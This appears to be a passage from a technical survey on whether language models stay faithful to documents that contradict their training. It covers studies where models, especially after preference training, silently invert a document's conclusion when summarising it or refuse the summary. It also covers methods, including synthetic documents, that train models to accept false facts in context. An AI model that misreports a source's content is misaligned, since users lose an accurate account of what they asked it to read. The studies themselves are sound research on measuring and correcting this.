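After DPO, for example, Tulu 3 8B faithfully summarised 96.2% of the confirming documents and 70.1% of the opposing ones, a gap of 26.1 percentage points.

The set has 940 pairs. Of these, 386 concern safety topics, including health misinformation and stereotypes, and 248 concern mathematics or facts unrelated to safety. The other 306 concern contested questions on which a model should have no firm belief, such as whether the multiverse is a scientific hypothesis. Another language model judged whether each summary was faithful. On a sample of 100 outputs, its verdicts all matched the majority view of five human raters.

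The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 points across 22 models and checkpoints. It was smallest for a Tulu 3 8B checkpoint with supervised training but no safety data, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model summarised at least 94% of the confirming documents faithfully, so the gap doesn't come from an inability to summarise. On the contested questions, the gap stayed within 5 points of zero.

Under one strict scoring rule, the judge counts a phrase such as "according to the document" as weakening the claim, and therefore as unfaithful. This rule matters most for a second test on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, where seven models gave unfaithful summaries 37% to 46% of the time, mostly because they hedged. A careful human would probably also attribute such claims to their author. A more serious error, which Zahraei and colleagues call silent inversion, was common on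 the paired documents. In these cases, the summary reported the opposite of the document's conclusion with no sign of the change.

### Is preference training the main source?

Zahraei and colleagues used the same documents for two other tasks. In one, the model answered a question about the study's conclusion. In the other, it decided whether the document supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. The table gives the gap in percentage points for each task.

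| Model | Stage | Summary | Question | Support or contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | SFT | 6.3 | 26.3 | 28.2 |
| | DPO | 26.1 | 23.2 | 31.4 |
| | RLVR | 23.2 | 21.9 | 30.0 |
| Tulu 3 70B | SFT | 4.2 | 13.0 | 34.1 |
| | DPO | 31.2 | 35.1 | 37.5 |
| | RLVR | 31.4 | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | SFT | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| | DPO | 11.3 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| | RLVR | 11.6 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 32B | SFT | 12.3 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
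| | DPO | 24.7 | 14.8 | 22.8 |
| | RLVR | 21.0 | 13.5 | 20.5 |

For summaries, the gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models, while RLVR changed it by less than 4 points. Tulu 3 70B summarised 91% of the opposing safety documents faithfully after supervised training and 36% after DPO. DPO also made the errors harder to notice, since silent inversions rose from 6% to 47% while hedged summaries rose only from 2% to 5%.

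The other tasks weaken the case against DPO. Tulu 3 8B already had a gap of 26.3 points on questions before any preference training, and DPO slightly reduced it. Its gap on the support-or-contradict task grew by only 3 points. Supervised training or pretraining had therefore already given this model a strong tendency to contradict documents, one that mostly didn't show in its summaries. The 22 checkpoints include no base model, so the comparison can't show how much of the tendency comes from pretraining.

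Preference training does not by itself predict a large gap. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has had preference training, has a gap of 7.2 points on summaries, smaller than that of OLMo 3 32B after supervised training alone. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has a gap of 26.1 points, so size seems to matter as well.

Zahraei and colleagues also ran the Tulu 3 training recipe themselves, starting from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. The gap on summaries was 9.7 points after supervised training and 21.8 after DPO. DPO was the largest single contributor in this run, but about 44% of the final gap was present before preference training began.

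The increase could come from the DPO algorithm or from the preference labels. Zahraei and colleagues propose that the preference data often mark a faithful summary of an objectionable document as the rejected response. As an indirect check, they gave pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses to Tulu 3's reward model. It scored the faithful response higher in 97% of pairs on contested questions and 79% on safety topics, but in only 23% of pairs on plain factual falsehoods. These responses came from templates, and the preference for faithful responses on safety topics disappeared with real model outputs, so the result depends on how the researchers build the pairs.

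They also repeated the DPO stage of Tulu 3 8B with 1,119 new pairs in which the faithful summary was the chosen response. The gap was 10.7 points, about half the 21.6 points of the ordinary DPO model on the same prompt. The supervised checkpoint from which both runs started had a gap of only 6.3 points, so the new run still widened the gap, but by much less than ordinary DPO did. Some of the benefit may come from leaving out the ordinary preference data rather than from the new labels. The researchers didn't measure how the change affected the model's safety or general ability.

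### Memory, values or the user's wishes?

A model might contradict a document because it has memorized a different answer, because it was trained not to repeat harmful claims, or because it predicts that the user would prefer a corrected version. These causes need different remedies, and comparing the paired documents partly distinguishes them.

When a model corrects the false statement that the second derivative of $x^5$ is $5x^3$, it is probably relying on memory, since the statement harms nobody. Across the 22 checkpoints, the gap averaged 16.8 points on facts and mathematics and 30.7 on safety topics. DPO widened both gaps. In Tulu 3 8B, it raised the gap from 6.1 to 21.0 points on facts and mathematics and from 10.8 to 52.4 on safety topics. The larger gap on safety topics doesn't show that values are responsible, because many of the safety claims are also false. For example, a document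 that recommends putting babies to sleep on their stomachs contradicts both a model's memory and its safety training.

Zahraei and colleagues tried to isolate the role of values by removing safety-related examples, such as refusals and warnings, from both the supervised and the preference data in their own training run. This had a large effect on the model's behaviour, lowering its average score on safety benchmarks from 80.1 to 48.4. But after DPO, the gap on safety topics fell only from 40.4 to 32.9 points, and the gap on facts and mathematics rose from 20.8 to 25.0. They conclude that safety training is a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics, but about four-fifths of that gap remained after the removal. One possible reason is that their filter kept examples in which the assistant corrects a mistaken fact, which could teach a model to correct documents too.

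The user's wishes are easier to test, because the prompt can state them. When Zahraei and colleagues told models to report only what the document states, without adding opinion, GPT-4o's rate of faithful summaries on opposing documents rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 83.2% to 97.0%. Much of these models' earlier unfaithfulness therefore looks like a wrong guess about the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 64.3% to 91.3% on mathematics, but only from 25.2% to 39.7% on stereotypes. This difference is the clearest sign in the data that learned values, and not just memory or a misunderstanding, lead a model to override a document. Claude often did so openly, by refusing to write the summary.

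The instruction can also make a model perform worse. Gemma 3 12B fell from 86.7% to 80.1% because it had often reported a claim and added a separate warning, and the instruction ruled out the warning. None of these prompts stated the user's opinion, so they don't measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's beliefs. Testing for sycophancy would require changing the user's stated view while keeping the document the same.

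A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show which cause is responsible. When asked to reason first, Claude argued that the document was misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy in 97% of the cases involving stereotypes, which suggests a concern about harm. But it made the same kind of argument in 86% of the cases involving plain factual falsehoods. Reasoning also didn't reliably improve faithfulness. It widened the gap for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

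### When does reinforcement learning favour the evidence?

RLVR had little effect on the gap in Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, but its rewards didn't distinguish between reporting a document faithfully and correcting it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a text game in which the reward does depend on giving up a learned rule at the right moment, though the evidence comes from the model's own failed attempts rather than a passage.

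In a typical game, the model faces a locked chest with a key and a hammer beside it. The key normally works in 80% of attempts. In a fraction $\nu$ of games the chest has changed, so that the key never works and the hammer does. After $k$ failures with the key, the probability that the chest has changed is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

If 5% of chests have changed, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. On the last attempt, the key works with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$ and the hammer with probability $\pi$, so the hammer is the better choice once $\pi$ exceeds about 0.44. The best player therefore tries the key twice before switching to the hammer.

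The researchers controlled the strength of the prior (the probabilities the model assigns before it gets any evidence) by writing the whole pretraining corpus, which was 9 million games by a scripted player that switched to the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$. This let them set how often a rule appeared, how often it changed and how often the corpus showed a timely switch. They pretrained models of about 10 million parameters, then trained the same models further with GRPO and compared their choices at the same points in the game.

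Reinforcement learning made the models less likely to switch from the key to the hammer when the key was still the better choice, and more likely to switch when it wasn't. Before reinforcement learning, the models closely matched the scripted player, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Afterwards, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. For a rule that changed in 30% of games, where one failure is enough to justify switching, they chose the hammer after one failure 67% of the time before reinforcement learning and 84% after.

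This worked only if the models already made the winning switch often enough. Of the runs with small groups, 9 of 10 learned to switch when the corpus showed the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, but none of 90 runs did when it showed the hammer in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer. In those 90 runs, training cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half, because choosing the key kept earning rewards.

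As with the London and Paris example, a GRPO group teaches nothing when all its attempts earn the same reward. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could therefore predict the outcome from the expected number of groups containing at least one winning switch. If the model sees each problem once, this is

$$D = \sum_i \big[1-(1-q_i)^N\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in a group and $q_i$ is the chance that one attempt at problem $i$ switches in time and wins. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning to switch.

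The formula explains why larger groups did worse with the same total of 102,400 attempts. Groups of 256 cover 400 problems, of which about 20 have a changed chest, so the hammer can earn a reward in at most about 20 groups. Only 1 of 10 runs with this group size learned to switch. Groups of 4 cover 25,600 problems, about 1,280 of them with a changed chest, and 9 of 10 runs learned to switch. More attempts also helped, and with four to eight times as many, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that no run had learned before. The threshold of 35 is specific to this game, but a similar one could apply to models that rarely accept a passage contradicting their memory.

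Models changed their choices less after each failure when a rule appeared in 900 training games than when it appeared in 90,000. This is probably because every game with the chest shows both that the key usually works and when to give up on it, so models learn both better from more games. Ordinary text about France's capital rarely shows the fact changing, so repetition mostly strengthens the fact itself. In the biographies of Kim and colleagues, the later paragraph restored the original fact after an error, which taught models to trust their memory of people who appeared often in training. How a model treats a familiar fact when it sees conflicting evidence therefore depends on what the training text shows happening after a conflict, as well as on how often the fact appears.

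In a real pretrained model, stronger priors were harder to override. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave OLMo-3-7B single decisions from the game, and after one failure the final version switched tools 95% of the time for weak rules and 74% for strong ones. Post-training had made the model more likely to switch after a failure, but it also widened the model's gap on summaries from 5.0 to 11.6 points, making it less faithful to documents that contradicted its priors. The game result is preliminary, because the model won only 60% of ordinary games, losing mostly through invalid replies, and the researchers couldn't train it further with reinforcement learning.

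## How do counterfactual examples teach a model to follow its context?

Counterfactual training examples discourage a model from answering from memory, as Goyal and colleagues illustrated with a one-layer model. If Taiwan replaces the true answer, Germany, in both the passage and the target, training can reduce the error only by making the model use the passage or memorise the false answer. Researchers have to check for this memorisation.

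### Training on swapped answers

Longpre and colleagues used their altered passages to measure the problem and then to correct it. They fine-tuned T5, a family of Google models from 2019, on Natural Questions. Each training question came with one retrieved passage, which didn't always contain the answer. They then tested the model on passages with swapped answers.

The model rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. Much of the memorised information that conflicted with the passage came from the fine-tuning itself. The memorisation ratio was 29.5% on training questions, but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared in training.

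Larger models memorised more. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% for a T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

Poor retrieval had a similar effect. Longpre and colleagues trained several models on lower-ranked passages, which contained the answer less often. The less often they did, the more the model later relied on its memory when a passage contradicted it. This makes sense, because a model can't learn to take an answer from a passage that doesn't contain it. Training on passages that always contained the answer brought the ratio close to its minimum, but such passages are expensive to collect.

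Another option is a model that can only select words from the passage. Its memorisation ratio was close to zero, as expected, but it still selected the wrong words at least 15% of the time on questions it had answered correctly before the swap. Preventing a model from using its memory therefore doesn't ensure that it finds the right answer in the passage.

On questions close to its training data, the T5 model also accepted famous people as substitutes more readily than obscure ones. When a name replaced a date or a number, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time. Longpre and colleagues point out that this gives some accidental protection against obviously false documents.

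They added altered copies of the training passages that contained the answer, which enlarged the training set by 25%. The table shows the effect in per cent. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the reference when the passage is unaltered.

| Test questions | Memorisation ratio, before | Memorisation ratio, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 29.5 | 2.6 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
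| New, answer seen in training | 27.1 | 1.9 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| New, answer not seen in training | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 | 0.6 | 21.4 | 25.8 |

The accuracy figures are better evidence that the model used its context, because the ratio leaves out answers that match neither source. Accuracy fell on the training questions, where memorised answers had helped, and rose most on questions whose answers were new to the model. Some of the gain could come from training on 25% more examples, since the comparison model was trained only on the original set.

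### Knowledge-aware fine-tuning

Swapped answers teach a model to trust passages, but they don't teach it when a passage is useless. Li and colleagues, a team at Google, addressed both needs with knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT). They wanted a model to rank its sources in this order:

$$\text{relevant context} \;>\; \text{memory} \;>\; \text{irrelevant context}$$

The training set contains four kinds of context, each with its own rule for the target. One of the questions is "In which country did Warsaw Pact officials meet to dissolve the alliance?" According to the original passage, ministers meeting in Hungary declared the pact disbanded on 25 February 1991. The last column of the table is based on the illustrative assumption that the pretrained model answers "Poland" when given the question alone.

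| Context | Rule for the target | Target for this question |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | True answer | Hungary (from context) |
| Counterfactual | Substituted answer | Russia (from context) |
| Irrelevant | Pretrained model's own answer | Poland (irrelevant context) |
| None | Pretrained model's own answer | Poland (empty context) |

To make the counterfactual example, Li and colleagues first used a pretrained T5 to generate a plausible false answer. Their prompt proposed "a game of writing fake answers" and included several examples, such as Somalia in place of Germany as the country the United States fought in the First World War. For the Warsaw Pact question, whose real answer is Hungary, T5 produced "Russia". The researchers discarded false answers that were too long or overlapped heavily with the true one. Software then replaced every "Hungary" in the passage with "Russia". The finished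 training pair has the altered passage and the question as input and "Russia (from context)" as the target.

Asking a model for a false answer gives more believable passages than choosing the answer at random. In an example from Longpre and colleagues, a random choice replaces Saint Peter at the gates of heaven with the fashion designer Mary Quant.

The words in brackets are part of the target, so the trained model also labels the passage as relevant or irrelevant. Li and colleagues checked these labels for the 11-billion-parameter T5 on 1,000 questions, half of them with a passage that contains the answer. Precision was 84% and recall was 98%. If these figures describe the "relevant" label, the model missed 10 of the 500 relevant passages and labelled about 93 of the 500 irrelevant ones as relevant.

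### Why train a model on its own wrong answers?

Most question-answering datasets use the true answer as the target, rather than an answer like "Poland", whatever the passage contains. Suppose the passage for the Warsaw Pact question is about Norman art, the target is "Hungary", and the model hasn't learned this fact. The answer is in neither the passage nor the model's weights, so training can only store the fact in the weights and reduce the influence of the irrelevant passage. Because the model has to work out for itself which passages are relevant, training can also reduce the influence of passages that do contain the answer.

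The model already answers "Poland" without a passage, so training with "Poland" as the target teaches it no new fact. It only has to learn not to change its answer when the passage is present. This training reinforces a mistake, but Li and colleagues accept that because they intend relevant passages to supply corrections when someone uses the model.

One test item shows the intended behaviour. The question asks how British art has survived in Normandy, but the passage describes how Norman art has survived in Britain, mostly as stonework and metalwork. The pretrained T5 and a conventionally fine-tuned version both answered "stonework and metalwork". The KAFT version answered "In museums" and marked the context as irrelevant.

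The method requires a record of what each model answers from memory. Li and colleagues collected it with prompts that contained a few sample questions and answers. Most of these prompts included some questions that the model usually got wrong, with "I don't know" or a question mark as the sample answer. This encouraged the model to abstain when it lacked the knowledge, and in those cases the training target was "unsure".

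Each model has its own gaps and errors, so each needs its own training set. Li and colleagues suggest a way around this but did not test it. When the context is irrelevant, the model being trained would also answer the question without the passage, and that answer would serve as the target. This would avoid the separate record but require two runs of the model for each such example.

### Results on T5 and PaLM

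Li and colleagues combined four public datasets: SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA, QASC (multiple-choice science questions) and T-REx (statements with a missing word). They drew easy irrelevant passages at random from the same dataset. For hard ones, which are on topic but lack the answer, they used passages identified by human labels in SQuAD 2.0 and retrieved TriviaQA passages that contain no version of the answer. According to their published mixture weights, about half of the training examples had a relevant, unaltered passage, about 46% had an irrelevant passage or none, and only about 5% were counterfactual.

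The experiments used two T5 models, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, and three PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion. PaLM was Google's largest language model in 2022, and newer models have since replaced both families. The main comparison was with "noisy fine-tuning", which uses the true answer as the target for every passage, relevant or not, and includes no counterfactual examples.

The "controllability" score is the counterfactual accuracy on TriviaQA questions that all five pretrained models could answer from memory. A reply counts as correct if it contains more than 80% of the words in the substituted answer. The "robustness" score uses SQuAD 2.0 questions whose passage is on the right topic but doesn't contain the answer. A reply passes if fewer than half of its words appear in the passage.

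The robustness score is a loose test of the goal because it only measures whether the model avoids copying from the passage. A model that invents an answer or replies "unsure" to everything would pass.

KAFT made the largest PaLM 24 times as controllable and 6 times as robust as noisy fine-tuning did. The two fine-tuned models performed similarly on regular passages. KAFT was the only kind of fine-tuning that consistently made models more controllable than they were after pretraining.

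These ratios depend heavily on how low the comparison model scored. Since no score can exceed 100%, a ratio of 24 means that noisy fine-tuning scored at most about 4%. The ratio could reflect a rise from 4% to 96% or from 1% to 24%. On the smaller models, noisy fine-tuning scored 15% (the 62-billion-parameter PaLM) and 37% (the larger T5), so even a perfect score would have been only 6.7 and 2.7 times as high.

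KAFT's robustness was 6 times that of noisy fine-tuning but only 1.6 times that of the pretrained PaLM. Noisy fine-tuning had therefore cut the model's robustness to about 27% of its original level, and this drop accounts for much of the sixfold difference. All the results come from single runs, so they don't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

### Noise in the training passages

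A model can also learn to follow false passages without training on any. Li and colleagues call a training example context noise if its target doesn't follow from the passage, or if its target requires the model to ignore a passage that contains the answer. They compared four versions of the training data, none with counterfactual examples, and estimated the noise in each by reading a small sample of the TriviaQA passages treated as relevant in that version.

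| Training data | Estimated noise in TriviaQA | Controllability, PaLM 62B | Controllability, T5 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | 63% | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT, relevant if the passage contains the answer | 35% | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT, with stricter filters | 5% | 33% | 54% |
| KAFT, without TriviaQA | 0% | 52% | 69% |

TriviaQA is noisy because its passages come from a retrieval system. A passage on Hungarian cooking contains the word "Hungary" but no information about where the Warsaw Pact ended. The stricter filters also counted the words the passage shared with the question and used a separate model to check that the passage entailed the answer.

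PaLM's controllability rose from 15% to 52% as the noise fell. This agrees with Longpre and colleagues' finding about poor retrieval, and with the effect of a few errors in Kim and colleagues' invented biographies.

Noise probably doesn't fully explain the last step, though. Cutting the estimated noise from 35% to 5% raised T5's score by 3 points, while removing the final 5% along with the rest of TriviaQA raised it by 15. The remaining data weren't clean either, since a manual check found that only about 90% of QASC's supposedly relevant passages were relevant. The test questions come from TriviaQA, so a model that trains on TriviaQA's true answers may memorise the kind of facts that the test contradicts. Removing the dataset would remove that training as well as the noise.

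A developer who wants a model to follow its documents should first check that the training passages support the target answers. This check requires no false passages, so it avoids the risk of teaching the model false facts.

### What each kind of example contributes

Li and colleagues next cut the larger T5's counterfactual training examples to 20%, 4% and 0% of their usual rate, and separately did the same with its irrelevant ones. With fewer counterfactual examples, the model followed altered passages much less often. With fewer irrelevant examples, it copied much more often from passages that had no answer. Each kind of example mostly affected the behavior it was meant to teach, although adding counterfactual examples made the model slightly less robust to irrelevant passages.

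The counterfactual examples had a large effect relative to their number. At a fifth of their usual rate, they would make up only about 1% of the training data. But a small share isn't always enough. Goyal and colleagues saw little benefit from adding 1% counterfactual examples to one instruction dataset, and even 10% in another didn't help on famous quotes.

Training on a larger amount of ordinary data did not work as well. UnifiedQA v2, a model of similar size trained on 20 question-answering datasets, did worse than the KAFT model on both scores.

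To find out whether the models had memorized the false answers, Li and colleagues asked the TriviaQA training questions again with no passage and counted how often each model gave the false answer from the question's counterfactual example. The smaller T5 gave it 6.1% of the time before KAFT and 7.2% afterwards. For the largest PaLM, the rate went from 0.6% to 0.7%. The rates weren't zero before KAFT, presumably because a pretrained model sometimes makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the false answers.

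Memorisation was therefore slight, at least when the counterfactual examples were a small part of a mixture that also contained many true answers. This check doesn't show whether the true answers became harder to recall, since training could weaken a memory without replacing it with the false answer.

### The recipe since 2025

*FaithfulRAG* (2025) criticises KAFT and similar methods as resource-intensive and hard to transfer to other models. Training the largest PaLM took 12,190 hours of chip time. Each model also needs a separate record of its own answers, which adds to the work.

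*Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* fine-tunes two small models instead of the large one, each about a tenth of its size. One learns to follow the context and the other to follow its own memory, from 7,568 examples each. The difference between their predictions is then used to shift the large model's predictions towards or away from the context. The same pair can be used with any larger model that has the same vocabulary.

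For *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built 99,094 counterfactual examples from SQuAD and TriviaQA. Like Longpre and colleagues, they swapped named entities, using software that picks replacements from a bank of 76,953 entities. The process takes about five and a half hours on one ordinary computer, and it succeeded on 56.7% of the questions. Most of the failures were questions whose answer isn't a named entity, so the dataset is of little use for questions that need an explanation or a yes-or-no answer.

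The software doesn't check meaning, and some of the passages are absurd. One has the actor David Soul born in "Amritsar, Illinois", because Amritsar replaced Chicago, and the same passage mentions the Amritsar White Sox. Pronouns also stay unchanged, so a "he" can end up referring to a woman. Xie and colleagues found that coherence affects whether models accept a passage, so training on these passages may teach a model to accept text that warrants doubt.

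Ju and colleagues report that all 200 passages passed an automated audit, but the audit covered only the SQuAD half of the dataset. In one of their TriviaQA examples, the target answer is "Sri Lanka", but the snippet still gives the rufiyaa as the currency of the Maldives. If the full passage also contradicts the target, the example is the kind of context noise that Li and colleagues found harmful. The dataset also has no irrelevant passages. Ju and colleagues haven't yet trained a model on it, so its value is untested. An AI agent did the research and drafted the paper, and human researchers supervised and checked the work.

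Another criticism is that artificial conflicts poorly represent real ones. In practice, the passage is often right and the model's memory wrong, as with the film producer whom ChatGPT misnamed. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test from such cases. They asked a model each question several times and kept the questions where at least half of its answers agreed. They then used two other language models to find cases where that answer contradicted an accurate passage. They found 7,318 of these natural conflicts in six standard datasets.

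Huang and colleagues compared KAFT and other methods with their own, which weakens the layers most active when a model ignores its context and then trains the model to prefer the passage. They report that their method consistently did better than strong alternatives on both the natural conflicts and a set of artificial ones. They based their analysis on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, so the comparison provides more recent evidence about KAFT but doesn't cover the largest current models.

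KAFT is easy to confuse with KaFT, a method for handling conflict between a model's memory and the answers in its training set. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *KaFT*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice medical questions with no passage in the prompt, so their results don't measure whether a model follows its context. They sampled 100 answers to each question from the model and sorted the questions into four equal groups by how often it was right. In training, they gave the group with the most conflict a tenth of the normal weight and the next group half. Mistral-7B's average score on six medical tests was 49.0% with these weights and 46.6% when every question had the same weight.

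Counterfactual examples also leave open how a model should combine a false premise with its other knowledge. If a prompt supposes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and asks what country the tower is in, the model should take the city from the prompt and the country from memory. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) finds that simple fine-tuning tends to teach shortcuts or damage the model's knowledge instead of teaching it to do this. Li and colleagues tested only whether a model could report the answer in an altered passage, which requires no further reasoning. DisentQA, which Neeman and colleagues developed independently at about the same time, uses counterfactual passages to train a model to give one answer from the passage and another from memory.

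*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to make models believe a false fact, rather than only give a one-word answer that agrees with it. For each false fact, a language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted, and the researchers keep 200 to 500 of them. They train a model to produce each document when the fact is in its prompt. The training loss covers only the document, so the model learns what follows from the fact and isn't trained to repeat it. This worked better than putting the fact in the prompt of a model without this training, but the effect didn't last when a user pushed back over several turns. Models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact, with nothing in the prompt, held to it more firmly.

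## Can preference pairs and rewards make a model more faithful to its context?

Supervised training on counterfactual examples shows a model only the answer it should produce. A preference pair adds an answer to avoid, which can be the one from the model's memory. A reward can discourage such answers without a written example, by giving a low score when the model answers from memory and contradicts the passage.

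### Faithful and stubborn responses

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train models to be faithful to their context, and built a benchmark, ConFiQA, for training and testing. They collected 30,295 facts about popular subjects, which models probably remember, from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. GPT-4 wrote a description of about 100 words around each fact, and software then replaced the object with another of the same type.

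ConFiQA has three tasks with 6,000 questions each. In the first, QA, the passage contains one false fact and the question asks for it. In the second, MR, the question requires a chain of two to four facts, one of which is false. For example, one passage describes the film *Gully Boy* as American instead of Indian, and the question asks for the currency of its country of origin, so the faithful answer is the US dollar. In the third, MC, every fact in the chain is false. One such passage describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as a US citizen and Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, as the US head of state.

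The replacement software makes mistakes. It changed a passage about *Gully Boy* to read "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", apparently because it mistook the word "in" for India's country code. As with older swapped passages, a model may therefore resist some altered passages because they are incoherent.

Each training pair has a faithful response, which reasons from the false facts, and a stubborn one, which reasons from the true ones. When the question asks who is head of state of Moore's country, the faithful response begins "Bobby Moore is a citizen of United States" and ends with Komšić. The stubborn one begins "Bobby Moore is a citizen of United Kingdom" and ends with Charles III.

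### How one pair changes the probabilities

Differentiating the DPO loss gives the direction of each update:

$$-\nabla \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_l)-h(y_w))\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The first term in the square brackets is the supervised update on the chosen response, and the second is what training on a pair adds. Both responses begin "Bobby Moore is a citizen of United", so the two terms cancel for those words. The first word that contributes to the update is the next one, where one response has "States" and the other has "Kingdom".

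In this invented example, the model gives "Kingdom" a probability of 0.85, "States" 0.10 and all other words 0.05. Supervised training on "States" raises its score by an amount proportional to 0.90 and lowers the score of "Kingdom" by an amount proportional to 0.85. DPO raises the score of "States" and lowers that of "Kingdom" by equal amounts, and leaves the other words' scores unchanged. So at this word, supervised training lowers the score of the remembered answer almost as much as it raises the score of the passage's answer. The larger difference is that supervised training also trains the model on the wording the two responses share.

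The DPO loss starts at 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, and counting only this word, it falls to 0.561 if training brings the probability of "States" to 0.60 and "Kingdom" to 0.30. But it would fall to the same value if "States" dropped to 0.05 and "Kingdom" to 0.025, with other words taking the remaining 0.925, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to follow its passage, so researchers also have to count the faithful answers.

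### Gains from Context-DPO

Bi and colleagues trained four small chat models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows the percentage of replies that give the passage's answer without also giving the original answer or denying the passage's claim.

| Model | QA, before | QA, SFT | QA, DPO | MC, before | MC, SFT | MC, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5 | 63.2 | 92.3 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 52.7 |
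| Llama3-8B | 35.8 | 36.9 | 69.7 | 21.7 | 23.5 | 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 54.9 |

The paper's headline improvements of 35% to 280% are relative gains averaged over the three tasks. Qwen2 has the largest gain, partly because its initial scores were so low. The 78% gain reported for Llama3 doesn't match its scores, which imply about 99%. Answers from memory also became rarer, falling from 43.3% to 11.6% for Qwen2 on QA, so the models moved to the passage's answer and not just to a third answer.

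The training generalized to passages from Natural Questions with swapped answers, where Llama3 went from 60.7% to 98.4%. It also helped when the prompt stated a new fact in one line, such as "Nissan is located in the country of China". With one worked example in the prompt, Mistral's accuracy on such questions rose from 53.6% to 74.2%.

Bi and colleagues checked general ability with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions whose prompts contain no passage. No model's score changed by much more than 2 points on any of the three measures. This is some evidence that the models kept their factual knowledge, but a multiple-choice test can't show whether their writing or reasoning suffered.

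Methods without training can achieve part of the gain. When the prompt attributed the passage to someone called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion", Qwen2 gave the passage's answer on QA 58.0% of the time, up from 24.0%. *SI-FACT* (2025), which trains a model to separate faithful answers from ones based on memory, also had a modest advantage over such methods. It raised context reliance from 57.3% to 76.0% on one conflict dataset, while context-aware decoding, which amplifies the passage's influence on each word as the model writes, reached 69.8% without training.

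ConFiQA scores also depend heavily on the prompt and the scoring rule. In tests by Bi and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer to 12.1% of the QA questions. A later study, *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), reported 52.2% under a rule that only required the reply to contain that answer.

### Is the rejected answer what matters?

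Supervised training on the faithful responses alone changed the scores by less than 2 points. Bi and colleagues conclude that SFT can't teach faithfulness in a way that generalises. *SFAD* (2026) supports this conclusion. On 200 held-out conflicts, its supervised model still relied heavily on memory, while the DPO versions relied more on the context.

Other results make this conclusion doubtful. Li and colleagues had already used supervised training to increase context reliance. Si and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on ConFiQA from 58.2% to 70.3% with ordinary SFT on 10,000 synthetic examples, and their rerun of Context-DPO did only slightly better, at 72.9%. When training on a benchmark's own answers has almost no effect, the most likely explanation is a weak training run rather than a limit of the method.

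### Ignoring a useful document and using a useless one

A model that learns only to prefer the passage may also take answers from passages that don't support them. In *KnowPO*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) called this error contextual overinclusion. They called the opposite error, in which the model ignores a document that answers the question, contextual ignorance.

Their prompts contain four documents, of which at most one answers the question. In one example, the question asks for the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US presidential election, and the model remembers Joe Biden. The example gives three kinds of pair:

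| Documents | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Error in the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One names Kamala Harris as the presumed nominee | Harris | Biden, from memory | Ignorance |
| The same | Harris | Mark Kelly, a possible running mate | Overinclusion |
| None answers the question, but one covers the 1968 election | Biden, from memory | Hubert Humphrey, the 1968 nominee | Overinclusion |

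The first kind of pair pushes the model towards its documents, and the third pushes it towards its memory. Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of the two. Models trained with more of the first kind followed useful documents more often but also absorbed more noise. Those trained with more of the third kind absorbed less noise but followed useful documents less often.

The researchers also wrote all the responses in a similar format and length, because the answers from memory were wordier than those from the documents. DPO tends to reward length, so the models could otherwise learn to prefer long answers instead of right ones. Without this step, Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese model from 2023, followed conflicting documents 54% of the time instead of 81%.

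Training used SFT and then DPO. The table gives results on questions from SQuAD 2.0, in per cent. "Follows" is how often the model gives the answer in a conflicting document, and "keeps" is how often it gives its own answer when all the documents are irrelevant.

| Training | Baichuan2-7B, follows | Baichuan2-7B, keeps | Llama2-13B, follows | Llama2-13B, keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
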